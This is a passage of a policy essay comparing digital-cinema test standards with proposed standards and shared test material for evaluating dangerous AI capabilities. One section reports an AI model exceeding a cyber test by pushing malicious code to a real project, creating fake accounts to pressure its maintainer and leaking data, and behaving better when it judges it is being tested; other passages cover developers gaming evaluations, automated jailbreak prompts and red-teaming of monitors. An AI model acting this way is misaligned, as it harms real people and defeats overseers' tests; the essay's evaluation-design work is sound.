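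5. *Effort.* Before the test, two engineers shall spend ten working days improving the model's results on separate practice tasks. They shall use a version that does not refuse to take part.
6. *Scoring.* A program shall count a task as solved only if the model returns the correct string. The tester shall report every run. The model complies if the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is below 20%.

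The numbers are only illustrations, and experts would need trials to choose better ones.

The first item has to distinguish a model from the product built around it. A company may add filters that block dangerous requests, which can make the product behave quite differently from the bare model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked NIST to make this distinction in a planned standard and to give separate guidance for models and products. SMPTE distinguished a projector from a finished cinema for the same reason, although what surrounds a model usually improves the result. A break-in test should cover the bare model, because someone who stole the weights would run them without the filters.

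The number of attempts allowed can change a result substantially. If a model has a 14% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%. In practice the increase would be smaller, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Five attempts may be the more realistic test, since a real attacker can often try again. A specification could reasonably use either number, but a 20% limit on success is stricter over five attempts than over one.

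Item 5 has no equivalent in cinema. A projector manufacturer wants a good picture, so it will set up its machine with care. An AI developer testing its model for dangerous skills has an incentive to get a low score, and could do so by giving the model poor instructions or counting a refusal as a failure. Requiring a minimum amount of effort makes this harder but can't rule it out, since two engineers could work for ten days and still achieve very little. An independent tester with the same access would be a better check.

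### One model, two scores

Item 2 gives every model the same setup, which may understate what a particular model can do. If a model solves 15% of the break-in tasks with the shared tools but 30% with tools adapted to it, it would meet a 20% limit only with the shared tools.

A customer choosing between models learns more from the score on the shared setup, because every model is tested the same way. A regulator worried about a dangerous skill should care more about the score on the adapted setup, because a determined attacker would also adapt the tools to the model. A specification for dangerous skills should require both runs and apply the limit to the higher score.

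### Why 14% may not be under 20%

Even with a fixed setup, a score is an estimate. Suppose a model solves 14 of 100 tasks. The tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that the testers might have written, and with another hundred the model might have solved 10 or 19. A confidence interval shows how far the true success rate could plausibly be from the observed one. For n tasks and an observed rate p, the 95% Wilson interval runs between

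[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

If p is 0.14 and n is 100, the interval is about 8.5% to 22.1%. The score is below 20%, but the true rate might not be, so the test has not shown that the model complies. If the model solves 56 of 400 tasks, its score is still 14%, but the interval narrows to between 10.9% and 17.7%, which is entirely below 20%, so the model complies.

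A specification could instead apply the limit to the score itself, as SMPTE does with light meter readings. That would be simpler but much riskier here, because the margin of error is much larger. With 100 tasks, a model whose true rate was 22% would score under 20% more than a quarter of the time.

The stricter rule makes short tests harder to pass. For the whole interval to stay below 20%, a model may solve at most 12 of 100 tasks, 64 of 400 (16%), or 175 of 1,000 (17.5%). A model with a true rate of 14% would pass the 100-task version only about one time in three, but the 400-task version nearly nine times in ten. The rule therefore usefully gives developers of fairly safe models good reason to pay for longer tests.

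The 400 tasks must also be different from one another. Running 100 tasks four times each produces 400 results, but these reveal little about how the model would do on new tasks, and the formula would give an interval that is too narrow. The 95% would also mean very little if a developer could repeat the whole test until the model passed, so the draft clause requires the tester to report every run.

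### Can anyone measure danger?

Brightness is a defined physical quantity, and laboratories can agree on what a candela is, but "dangerous capability" has no such definition. Two experts could accept that a model solved 14% of the break-in tasks and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. One might point out that real networks have defenders who notice an intruder. The other might reply that an attacker can try thousands of networks and needs to succeed only once.

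The Frontier Model Forum makes a version of this objection by comparing a general-purpose model with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. Test requirements for the X-ray program are fairly easy to write because it has one kind of input, a narrow range of outputs and familiar ways of going wrong. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The point seems right, although the forum's members have an interest in flexible rules because they would have to pass any such test.

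The forum suggests measuring "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. If amateurs solve 12% of the tasks with ordinary software and 14% with the model's help, the model has added little. If they had solved only 2% without the model, the same 14% would be alarming. Marginal risk is a better measure than the raw score, but if "ordinary software" includes rival models already on sale, each new model may add only a little to the last one, and the total danger can keep growing while every developer passes.

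Standards organisations already struggle with disputed concepts. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in language models. One explained that standards bodies were used to purely technical questions, where someone could say "Here is the measurement. Here is the metric." Fairness, by contrast, depends on circumstances and the law. Another interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for discrimination would be illegal to deploy in Britain. One ISO document treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy, which avoids the moral question.

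People probably disagree less about values when they judge danger than when they judge fairness. Few people in any country think a model should help strangers break into hospital networks. The disagreement is mostly about facts, such as whether success on a test network predicts success on a real one. Researchers can investigate that, at least in principle, by comparing test scores with results from exercises on realistic networks.

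Cinema is also a close comparison because nobody ever measured "better than film" either. An annex to SMPTE's brightness standard mentions the difficulty "of specifying artistic quality in scientific terms". It therefore defines a normal film as one that gives the intended artistic impression when a projector shows it under the specified conditions. This let SMPTE standardise the projection conditions while leaving artistic decisions to filmmakers.

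An AI specification could similarly define the break-in test exactly and have results reported as a score, such as "solves 14% of these tasks", without calling the model safe or dangerous. People who disagree about the danger could still agree on the score. They could debate what limit to set separately, and change it as evidence accumulates without changing the test.

Filmmakers could check SMPTE's work by looking at the screen. If a white level of 48 cd/m² had made every film look dull, they would have noticed within minutes. Nobody can see how dangerous a model is by looking at it, and the clearest sign that a test was measuring the wrong thing might be an accident. An AI specification therefore needs an equivalent of SMPTE's visual check of the white screen. Even if a model passes every fixed task, experts should have time to explore it freely and report anything worrying that the tasks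 missed. Their report would be hard to turn into a score, but it should still count in the decision whether to release the model.

### What is ready to standardise

NIST has been trying to speed up AI standards by publishing early "zero drafts" for comment. One of these projects covers AI testing and evaluation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's September 2025 comments, NIST recognised in its outline that mathematical proof of correct behaviour is often impossible for large models and that evaluations usually produce probabilities. It also noted that testers can't easily break a large model into parts and check each one, as they might with a projector.

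The forum wanted an appendix on advanced general-purpose models. It also asked NIST to clarify whether the standard would cover both compliance tests, which have to stay the same for everyone, and the tests engineers use while improving a model, which may change every day. For biological or cyber risks, the forum wanted rules on bringing in specialists such as virologists, since AI researchers may not recognise a dangerous answer. These requests are sensible, and none requires agreement on a pass mark.

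Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies should stick to well-established matters, such as vocabulary and how a company manages risk, and leave the detailed tests to newer, faster organisations. Their evidence comes from work on fairness, but their main reason, that formal standards are slow to write, applies at least as strongly to dangerous skills. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. ISO has faster procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi consider even these slow relative to the pace of AI development. The faster procedures also involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

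For AI, a formal standard could require a developer to test for certain dangers, keep records and publish results in a common format. A body such as SAFA, or a more independent one, could maintain the tests and replace them every few months. DCI and SMPTE divided the work almost the other way round, with SMPTE, the standards organisation, supplying much of the detail. That suited a format that cinemas would use for decades.

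Companies would have less reason to adopt such a standard than cinemas had to adopt DCI's. Roberts and Ziosi compare standards that make products work together, such as railway gauges, with standards that limit harm to others. Industry usually writes the first kind without much prompting, but companies tend to need pressure from regulators or customers before they follow the second. Several interviewees said that OpenAI and some other leading developers had largely stayed away from formal standards work. One suggested reason was that they had no commercial need for compatible models.

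Letting a formal standard refer to tests that a private group can change at will also carries some risk. If a law required developers to pass "the current version", and the developers controlled that version, they could weaken the law by changing the tests. A standard could instead refer to a dated version, and require a public explanation and an independent review before a newer one replaced it.

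## Making shared test material and replacing it as it ages

DCI's specification set requirements for projectors, but engineers still needed a film to test the projectors with. The studios were reluctant to lend clips from their own releases, as Mitchell (2004) reports in *Digital Cinema Initiatives*, so DCI and the American Society of Cinematographers (ASC) made a test film called Standard Evaluation Material (StEM) and offered it to other companies. AI developers would need shared test material too, but they would have to keep much of it secret and replace it far more often.

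### An Italian wedding

DCI and the ASC first discussed at length which images would "stress test" a projector. SMPTE's *ASC and DCI Creating Digital Cinema Test Film* (2003) lists some of their choices, including nuances of colour, contrast, texture and camera movement. The cinematographer Dante Spinotti came up with a script about an Italian wedding, and Allen Daviau directed it on Universal's back lot over two days in August 2003. They filmed the party in daylight, at dusk and at night, and in rain and fog. Lace veils, glass and confetti supplied fine detail, which heavy compression tends to smear.

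The crew shot more than two hours of footage on 35 mm and 65 mm film, and editors cut it to 12 minutes, according to Digital Cinema Initiatives' *DCI Announces Completion and Availability of “StEM Mini-Movie” for Digital Cinema Testing* (2004). The film has no plot and includes 30 seconds of computer animation from Disney's *Treasure Planet*. A post-production company scanned the footage at 6K, or about 6,000 pixels across, into files with 16 bits per colour value (American Cinematographer, 2005). Technicians then made copies in 4K and 2K, the two formats in the specification. The scan held more detail than either format, so a flaw on the screen probably came from the equipment. Manufacturers and standards organisations could ask Walt Ordway for the film in several formats, including a 35 mm print for comparison.

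At a demonstration in March 2004, DCI showed film on one part of the screen and a digital projection of the same shots beside it. Mitchell sat in the third row and found only the night-time fog less than satisfactory in the digital version, though he still preferred film. He also pointed out that DCI had not compressed the digital pictures, which it would have to do for cinemas. In August DCI invited anyone interested to another side-by-side comparison, which used two 2K projectors to imitate a 4K one (Hogan, 2004).

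DCI chose JPEG 2000 compression that same summer (Bilgin and Marcellin, *JPEG2000 for Digital Cinema*). Howard Lukk, DCI's director of technology, had asked for images that would be hard to compress. Engineers can compress such images at several data rates, show each version to viewers, and look for the lowest rate at which nobody sees a difference. ISO/IEC's *Digital Cinema Evaluation Procedures* (2001) assumed viewers sitting 1.5 to 3 screen heights away, where flaws are easier to see than in an ordinary television test. The ASC says StEM helped establish the specification's parameters and helped manufacturers check their products against it (*ASC Presentation of Standard Evaluation Material II*). It is unclear how much StEM determined any single parameter, such as the limit of 250 megabits per second.

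### "The Mission"

By 2021 the wedding footage no longer tested everything new equipment could do. In Giardina's *American Society of Cinematographers Unwraps StEM2 Project to Test New Tech*, the director Jay Holben explained that screens could show brighter highlights and a wider range of colours than in 2004. Holben wrote and directed the replacement, StEM2, which the ASC released in 2022. It is a 16-minute short called *The Mission*, in which three scientists dig a mysterious ore out of a cave and flee villains.

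Most scenes contain something difficult. The film moves between a dim cave and a bright desert, and the ASC included smoke, dust and a fade from a fully white screen to test compression (*Production Wraps on Standard Evaluation Material II (StEM2)*). Fast action reveals uneven motion, which is more noticeable in high-contrast pictures. The film has versions for peak brightness levels of 48 (DCI's original target for a cinema screen), 108, 300 and 1,000 cd/m². The ASC planned about 25 formats for cinemas and homes, at resolutions up to 8K.

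StEM2 is free to use. In August 2022 the Academy Software Foundation (2022) put it in an open library under a standard licence, so developers don't need to seek legal approval for each new piece of content. Thirty-three studios, technology companies and other backers had contributed money or services, and the ASC's list of supporters includes the projector makers Barco and Christie.

In July 2026 the ASC released a third set, StEM3-VP, for checking the LED walls that filmmakers use as backdrops (Academy Software Foundation's *American Society of Cinematographers (ASC) Contributes StEM3-VP Project*, 2026). It does not replace StEM2, which has a different purpose. StEM2 succeeded the original StEM after about 18 years.

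### Why everyone could have a copy

A projector does not learn from the films it shows, so playing the wedding footage a thousand times does not change how it displays the next film. Viewers judge the picture on the screen, and if a projector blurs lace, they can see the blur however many times it has played that footage.

A dishonest manufacturer could still have tuned its equipment to StEM, or programmed it to recognise the film. But settings that improve how rain, fog and lace look in one film will probably do the same in others. If the settings did not, cinema owners would notice as soon as they showed another film. Open access also let a buyer repeat a manufacturer's demonstration with the same 12 minutes of film.

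An AI developer can train a model on a published test, deliberately or by accident. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns that a model trained on test questions may do better on those questions without becoming as much safer in general. Evaluators who reuse the same questions therefore cannot tell whether a good score reflects general safety or training on the test.

### What happens to a published question

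Developers train models on large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a researcher posts a test question with its answer, later models may train on both, even if nobody intends to cheat. Private questions can leak too, because a tester usually has to send them to the developer's computers, which may record them.

Organisations that write tests now take precautions against this. When MLCommons released its AILuminate safety test, it stressed that none of the models had advance knowledge of the questions. KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate* called such advance knowledge a common problem. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, was using a private set of knowledge questions in one of its indexes. The same index includes a test that moves or rewords the possible answers to see whether a model still makes the same choice, so a model that had memorised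 "the answer is C" would do badly.

These precautions don't measure how much models gain from having seen a test. To measure that, a tester would need old and new questions on the same skills and of equal difficulty. A change in the rankings after someone replaces the questions isn't enough, because it can have other causes. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered Artificial Analysis's main index in fourth place in October 2026 and lost that place about a week later, when the firm updated the index (Pearl, 2026, *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*). Moonshot might have trained the model on material close to the old questions, but the new index could also have given more weight to skills the model lacked.

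Even a secret test becomes less useful as models improve. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions from many disciplines, designed to be very hard. In early 2025 the best model scored 8% (Phan et al., 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). The scores aren't perfectly comparable because of the tool use, and some of the published questions may have reached the training data. But models became much more capable in those 22 months, so most of the rise is probably real.

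Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as one of 14 "legacy evaluations". Its current main index has nine tests, including HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026, so the replacement may not last long either.

The wedding film aged in this second way, because equipment improved beyond what it could test. AI tests also age through leaks, which can make an old test look as if it still works. A high score on a leaked safety test may only mean that the model was trained on the questions.

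### When the model knows it is a test

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into computers by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the model internet access and switched off some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

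In August, AISI was unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test (Axios, 2026, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). Its researchers then replayed the situation in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

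AISI (2026) reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays but more often said they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the drop in attacks comes from better training or from awareness of the test (XenoSpectrum, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*).

Suppose an old model attacks in 20% of runs. A newer model thinks it is being tested in 80% of runs and attacks in 5% of those. In the remaining runs, it takes the situation to be real and attacks 20% of the time. Its overall attack rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%. The test appears to show a large improvement, but the new model is as dangerous as the old one to people it believes are real.

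Awareness of being tested can also worsen a model's score. Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets on the grounds that they were simulated, so a developer could argue that the test made the model look worse than it was. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that the situation is simulated. This seems right, since a model that believes on poor grounds that its victims are imaginary could make the same mistake outside a test.

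Good behaviour in a test is less reliable evidence when the model has said that it is being tested. A shared specification could require testers to publish how often this happens and to report results separately for the runs in which it doesn't. This would not catch a model that recognised the test without saying so. Testers could also make tests harder to recognise by building scenarios from records of ordinary work for customers, with the customers' permission.

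Publicity makes the problem worse. AISI published its first report on the incident on 4 August 2026, so a model trained after that date may have descriptions of the malicious code and the fake accounts in its training data. The scenario is still useful for studying what Mythos 5 did, but it will become steadily less useful for testing new models.

### Dangerous questions and interested authors

Some test material would be harmful if misused. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a tester needs questions on the subject and an answer key, which could serve as a set of instructions. Prompts, the written requests that a tester sends to a model, can also be dangerous if they are good at getting past its safeguards. In a small study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a program that keeps adjusting its prompts to the model under attack. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues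 (2025) report in *AILUMINATE* that the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Publishing the final prompts would help attackers at least as much as testers.

According to its AILuminate page, MLCommons's draft test of such attacks concentrates on models with public weights, and the report does not name the models. Outsiders can therefore learn how the test works without learning which models are easiest to attack, but they cannot use the results to choose a model.

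A developer that helps write a hidden test knows some of the questions that it and its rivals will face. Suppose the reference rate, set by the least harmful small public models, is 2% of answers breaking the rules, and a developer's model breaks them in 4%. On AILuminate's scale, that model gets a grade of "Fair" because its rate is twice the reference. If the developer knew half the prompts and trained its model to refuse all of them, the rate on the test would fall to 2% and the grade would rise to "Good", even though the model's answers to other harmful requests might hardly change.

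Companies that make AI models already contribute to tests of them. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of how well AI agents find and fix security flaws, with partners including IBM and NVIDIA, which both develop AI models. The index uses open tests and tests that partners contributed. Neither company is known to have gained an unfair advantage. Still, a contributor's model should probably be graded only on questions that other people wrote, and its score on the contributor's own questions published separately so readers can see whether it does much better on those.

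### AILuminate: a public half and a secret half

AILuminate is AI's closest equivalent to a shared industry test with a secret part. It measures whether a chatbot gives dangerous or unacceptable answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, weapons, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons' question-and-answer page describes version 1.1, which covers English and French, although another MLCommons page still labelled the safety test 1.0 in June 2026. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, a later page, adds Chinese and lists 59,624 prompts and 109 tested models across all AILuminate tests.

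Each language has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, and each set has 1,000 prompts per category. MLCommons had its suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as one set needed (*Robust Assessment Standard*) and divided them at random, so a model should score about the same on both sets. MLCommons calls the practice set public, but Ghosh and colleagues explain that only a tenth of it is openly published and that developers can ask for the rest.

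A developer can use the practice prompts as often as it likes and see which ones its model failed. For an official grade, MLCommons sends the hidden prompts to the model and returns only a report of the grades. It also hides the group of AI models that judges the answers. Otherwise a developer could use the same judges as a filter, block every answer they rejected, and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe product.

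Comparing results on the two sets can also reveal cheating. Suppose a model breaks the rules on 1% of practice prompts and 2% of official ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, chance would rarely produce a gap larger than about 0.3 percentage points, so the developer has probably trained on the practice set, which MLCommons asks developers not to do.

This check can't detect a leak from the official set, so MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve. It can rotate them into the official test and see whether models do worse on the new ones. But a small batch gives only a rough estimate. If 1,200 of the 12,000 prompts are new and a model fails about 2% of the time, its failure rates on the new and old prompts have to differ by more than roughly 0.8 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

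To limit the advantage of insiders, MLCommons bought its prompts from three outside suppliers, chosen from more than 25 candidates. Each wrote about a third of the prompts, and contracts forbade them to license the prompts to anyone else. However, MLCommons had not searched the web for copies of its prompts, according to a list of safeguards in Ghosh and colleagues' paper. Such a search would have been an easy precaution.

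The working group behind AILuminate includes people from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, as well as Stanford, Oxford and RAND. So all three companies planning SAFA have already taken part in a shared safety test run by somebody else. MLCommons is a non-profit whose board is meant to balance universities, small companies and large ones. It argues that there is "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. That may be true of a test whose results mostly interest specialists, but the incentive would grow if developers lost customers over poor grades.

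When MLCommons runs AILuminate on a model through its developer's online service, the developer's computers receive every hidden prompt. The developer could record the prompts and train its next model on them. MLCommons can permanently ban a model from the benchmark if its developer breaks the rules, but it first has to discover the violation. Running a copy of the model on computers the custodian controls would be safer, if developers would allow it.

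The test is also much narrower than the ones SAFA would need. Each item consists of one message and one graded answer, so the test cannot show what an agent might do over several hours with a command line. MLCommons has a group working on tests for agents. Those tests are likely to be harder to keep secret because each task involves a whole simulated network or office.

### Fresh questions and government laboratories

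A tester could instead generate new tasks for every test. In the break-in exercise, a program might build a different network each time, moving the security flaw to another machine and the secret string to another folder. Memorising the route through last month's network would then be of little help to a model. MLCommons' experience with PRISM Eval also suggests that testing with a fixed list of prompts may understate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

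New test material makes results harder to compare. If one model gets an easier network than another, its higher score means little. Testers can reduce this problem by giving every new set to the same reference model. Suppose a reference chatbot breaks the rules 2% of the time on an old set of prompts and 3% on a new one, while the tested model goes from 3% to 4.5%. The new prompts are harder, but the tested model still breaks the rules 1.5 times as often as the reference. AILuminate bases most of its grades on this kind of ratio, though it would need to keep the same reference long enough to compare the old and new sets.

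The most dangerous tests probably belong in government laboratories. AISI is part of a British government department and can test models with their safety filters switched off, without having to publish its method. A government laboratory has no model to sell and may have access to classified knowledge about weapons. But each country might insist on its own secret tests, and a developer told only that it had failed would have trouble fixing the fault or challenging the result.

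A government laboratory is not automatically safe either. AISI discovered what the agents had done only after its security team noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026 (AISI's *Incident Report*). AISI has since improved its isolation and monitoring, and no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Any custodian of dangerous tests would need similar protections to prevent both the models and the test questions from getting out.

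Different tests call for different arrangements. A neutral custodian could hold the hidden questions about ordinary harmful requests, while developers practised on a public set. Break-in tasks could come from a generator that the custodian controls. Tests involving biological weapons could stay in government laboratories, which would report a result without showing anyone the answer key.

### How often to replace a test, and who could pay

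Humanity's Last Exam gives a rough idea of how quickly a hard test becomes easy. The best score on it rose by about 66 points in 22 months, or three points a month. At that rate, the best score on a new exam would rise from 8% to 90% in a little over two years. The best score on HLE-Diamond, which was 68% in October 2026, would reach 90% in about seven months. Progress may slow near the top, since some questions in any exam are ambiguous or wrong.

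Leaks are harder to predict. Suppose a custodian runs 50 official tests a year on developers' own computers, and each carries a 1% chance that the questions end up in training data. A question used for a year then has a roughly 40% chance of leaking (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), rising to 63% over two years. Good security could make the true figures much lower, but a year looks like a sensible maximum for a secret question.

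| Test material | What wears it out | Reasonable replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Film for testing projectors | New display technology | StEM lasted about 18 years |
| Public practice questions | Training on them | Yearly, to match the official set |
| Secret official questions | Gradual leaks | A quarter of them every three months |
| Scenarios for judging behaviour | Models that recognise them | New ones for each major model |
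| Hard tests of ability | Better models | A harder set every 18 to 24 months |

These intervals are estimates, and a custodian that finds evidence of a leak should replace questions at once. It should also keep some old questions in each new set to compare scores across versions.

Replacing a quarter of AILuminate's official prompts every three months would take 12,000 new prompts a year in each language. At an assumed $25 per prompt, including checks, that would cost $300,000 per language. Break-in tasks take far more work. If each costs $5,000 to build and test, a yearly set of 400 would cost $2 million. Split among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the tasks and the prompts for one language would cost each company less than $800,000 a year, a small sum for companies with revenues in the billions.

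Donated money, equipment and services were enough for StEM2's five-day shoot, but a custodian that needed donations every three months would not be free to offend its donors. MLCommons also depends on sponsors, and when it launched AILuminate it offered to include their models in the published results. Advance payments from a joint body's members would be steadier, but the members should have no say over which suppliers write the questions. Governments could pay for the tests they run themselves. A fee for each official test, discounted for small developers, could cover the computing. The custodian should not depend on these fees to fund the questions, because it would then earn more by testing more often, which would expose the questions faster.

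## Testing products and declaring the result

By early 2006 the studios had a specification and a test film, but nobody had written down how a laboratory should test a projector. Manufacturers made their own claims. In March the Belgian manufacturer Barco (2006) announced that its cinema projectors were "DCI Ready" because it was building them to DCI's hardware requirements. The claim may have been true, but cinema owners had no agreed way to check it.

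### Twenty months to write the tests

Giardina reported that DCI and the Fraunhofer Institute first planned to spend four months writing procedures and test data and three months testing them. The Compliance Test Plan took twenty months, from February 2006 to October 2007, and CineCert joined for the last six months.

The amount of work probably explains much of the delay. The plan covered version 1.1 of the specification and every SMPTE standard it referred to, some of which SMPTE was still writing in 2006. The plan also needed separate procedures for each class of device, including the projectors, servers and media blocks listed in SMPTE Motion Imaging Journal (2007). A media block is the circuit board that decrypts a film and decompresses its pictures.

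DCI licensed its first three laboratories, CineCert, Keio University and the Media Innovation Center, in 2008, when the specification was about three years old and cinemas had already installed thousands of projectors. Digital Cinema Report quoted the studios as promising buyers "the assurance that equipment and products have been rigorously reviewed".

An AI standards body could save time by drafting each test alongside the requirement it checks. Drafting a test alongside DCI's flicker rule would have shown early on that the rule specified nothing measurable.

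### One media block in the laboratory

A manufacturer with a new media block first chooses a licensed laboratory and submits the device with its technical documents. An examiner reads the documents to check requirements that can't be seen from outside the device, such as where it stores its decryption keys.

The laboratory then runs the practical tests. It plays specially prepared films and compares the output with what the specification requires. Some of the material is deliberately faulty. For example, if the laboratory loads an expired decryption key, the media block should refuse to play the film. A projector goes through similar steps, with more time spent measuring light and colour.

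The media block also needs a security validation under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for equipment that encrypts or decrypts data. According to Cinepedia, DCI requires Level 2 of the standard plus some constraints of its own. At that level, opening the device to get at the keys should leave visible traces. DCI's laboratories cannot do this validation, so a specialist laboratory does it and sends a report to NIST and its partner, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

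Dolby was the first server maker to earn the certificate, according to von Sychowski. Its *CAT862 Dolby JPEG 2000/MPEG-2 Media Block IDC Security Policy*, a published description of one validated product, places the security boundary at the edge of the circuit board but excludes the parts outside a hard metal case because they have no security function. It also names the three hardware revisions it applies to. If Dolby made a fourth, a buyer could not assume that the old validation covered it. NIST has rules for keeping a validation in force when a manufacturer changes the software.

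John Hurst, CineCert's chief technology officer, estimated in 2008 that DCI's tests would take six to eight weeks. He expected security validation to take a year to eighteen months, because examiners review the design as well as the finished device. Many manufacturers had already started security validation by then. Giardina reported both estimates in the Hollywood Reporter article *Compliance a Focus of D-Cinema Rollout*.

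At the end, the laboratory reports the results and DCI lists the product on its compliance website.

### Seven thousand projectors that might have failed

The FIPS security requirement caused trouble as soon as the laboratories were ready. About 7,000 projectors worldwide used Texas Instruments' DLP Cinema technology, including roughly 4,800 of the nearly 5,000 digital projectors in American cinemas. Several people who knew the specification told Giardina that these projectors might fail because they did not meet the FIPS requirement.

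If every studio had refused to supply films for these projectors, about 96% of America's digital screens would have lost their main source of films. The studios wanted digital cinema to spread, so a strict reading of the specification would have hurt them too. Nancy Fares of Texas Instruments said the company had a workaround that gave the studios the security they had envisioned. Hurst said some studios considered the projectors reasonably secure and would keep supplying films for them, while others had not announced a decision. Other observers expected the studios to make an exception for equipment already in use.

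Texas Instruments meanwhile developed second-generation projectors, due in late 2009, that it expected to meet every requirement. The first-generation projectors went on showing studio films for years. This was a sensible compromise, since cinema owners had bought the machines before anyone could test them. But because so many were in use, the studios accepted equipment that might not have met their own specification.

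AI developers would face similar pressure if they introduced a test after customers had come to depend on a model. Neither the developer nor a hospital that had built its record-keeping around the model would welcome a failing result. A test is easier to enforce if it starts with the next model, before anyone has bought it.

### Who pays, and what a listing means

Laboratories offer DCI testing as a service, so the manufacturer is the customer and presumably pays for the tests, as in most product testing. This gives the laboratory some reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies have with the issuers that pay them. That reason is weaker here than usual because the test plan leaves the laboratory little to decide and each studio may refuse to accept its reports.

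Keio University still offers DCI compliance testing, according to its *Digital cinema technology* page. The other two licences from 2008 may have lapsed, so manufacturers should check the current list of authorised laboratories on DCI's website.

A listing means that a laboratory has tested a particular product under DCI's plan, but it does not guarantee that the product will play everything a cinema might receive. DCI's tests leave out some of SMPTE's standards, including those for accessibility features such as captions (Cinepedia), so a cinema owner who needs captions has to ask about them separately.

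### How HDMI does it

HDMI, the connection between televisions and other home equipment, has stricter rules about who must test. A company needs a licence to make HDMI products, and the licence requires testing. According to HDMI Licensing Administrator's *Testing Policies*, the company must test a sample itself before mass production, then send its first product of each type to an authorised testing centre. The types are sources (such as disc players), displays, repeaters and cables.

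Once one of its televisions has passed, the company doesn't have to submit another, though it must still test each new product itself. This keeps costs low for a company that sells fifty similar televisions a year, but the fiftieth may have a fault that no outsider has looked for. The administrator therefore warns that a pass does not guarantee that a product will work correctly or connect to any other product.

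DCI had no licence to withhold, so it could not require anyone to submit a projector for testing. A body for AI testing could put that requirement in its membership contract. But the body should not copy the rule about first products, because two televisions from one factory usually have much in common, while a developer's next model may be able to do dangerous things that its last one could not.

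### What counts as the AI product

A projector stays much the same after it leaves the laboratory, but an AI product can change the next day if the developer relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this "configuration drift" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Customers may be using a riskier product even if the model is identical to the one an auditor tested.

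They also warn against testing only a company's best-controlled product. A developer may have an experimental model, a special version for a large customer, and an internal tool with wider permissions than anything it sells. An auditor who finds the public chatbot well controlled has learned little about these. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. A model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but carry it out in pieces when working through a long chain of software tools.

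Nobody could test every combination. Three versions of a model, four filter settings and five sets of tools make 60 possible products. Running the 400 break-in tasks from the earlier draft clause on each would take 24,000 attempts, and the list of tested products would be out of date as soon as the developer added a tool.

One answer is to test the riskiest combination, usually the most capable version with its filters off and its best tools connected. If that stays under the limit, weaker combinations probably do too. This works fairly well for a skill such as breaking into computers, but less well for behaviour, because it may not be obvious which combination makes a model most likely to deceive its user.

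The tester must also confirm that customers get the model it tested. A laboratory with a copy of the weights can compare digital fingerprints. A laboratory with only internet access to the model can collect a large sample of answers and check whether the public version produces the same statistical pattern. Brundage and colleagues include the statistical check among the methods for their more thorough audits.

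The security rules for media blocks are a useful precedent for handling changes. A developer could report every change to the tester, which would decide whether it needed no test, a short recheck or a full test. For example, a new colour scheme in the app would need no test, but further training would need a full one.

### Who could do the testing

Several kinds of organisation already test frontier models. CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, worked with its British counterpart in late 2024 to test one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without needing permission, because anyone can download the weights. 李佳 reports that some of the people planning SAFA want to add tests to CAISI's.

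The UK AI Security Institute can also draw on government knowledge of threats. But British officials cannot order an American developer to submit a model before release, so they depend on the developer's cooperation.

METR, a non-profit, reports on its *Updates* page that in 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. It also sent a staff member to attack the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Each exercise took three weeks and found new weaknesses.

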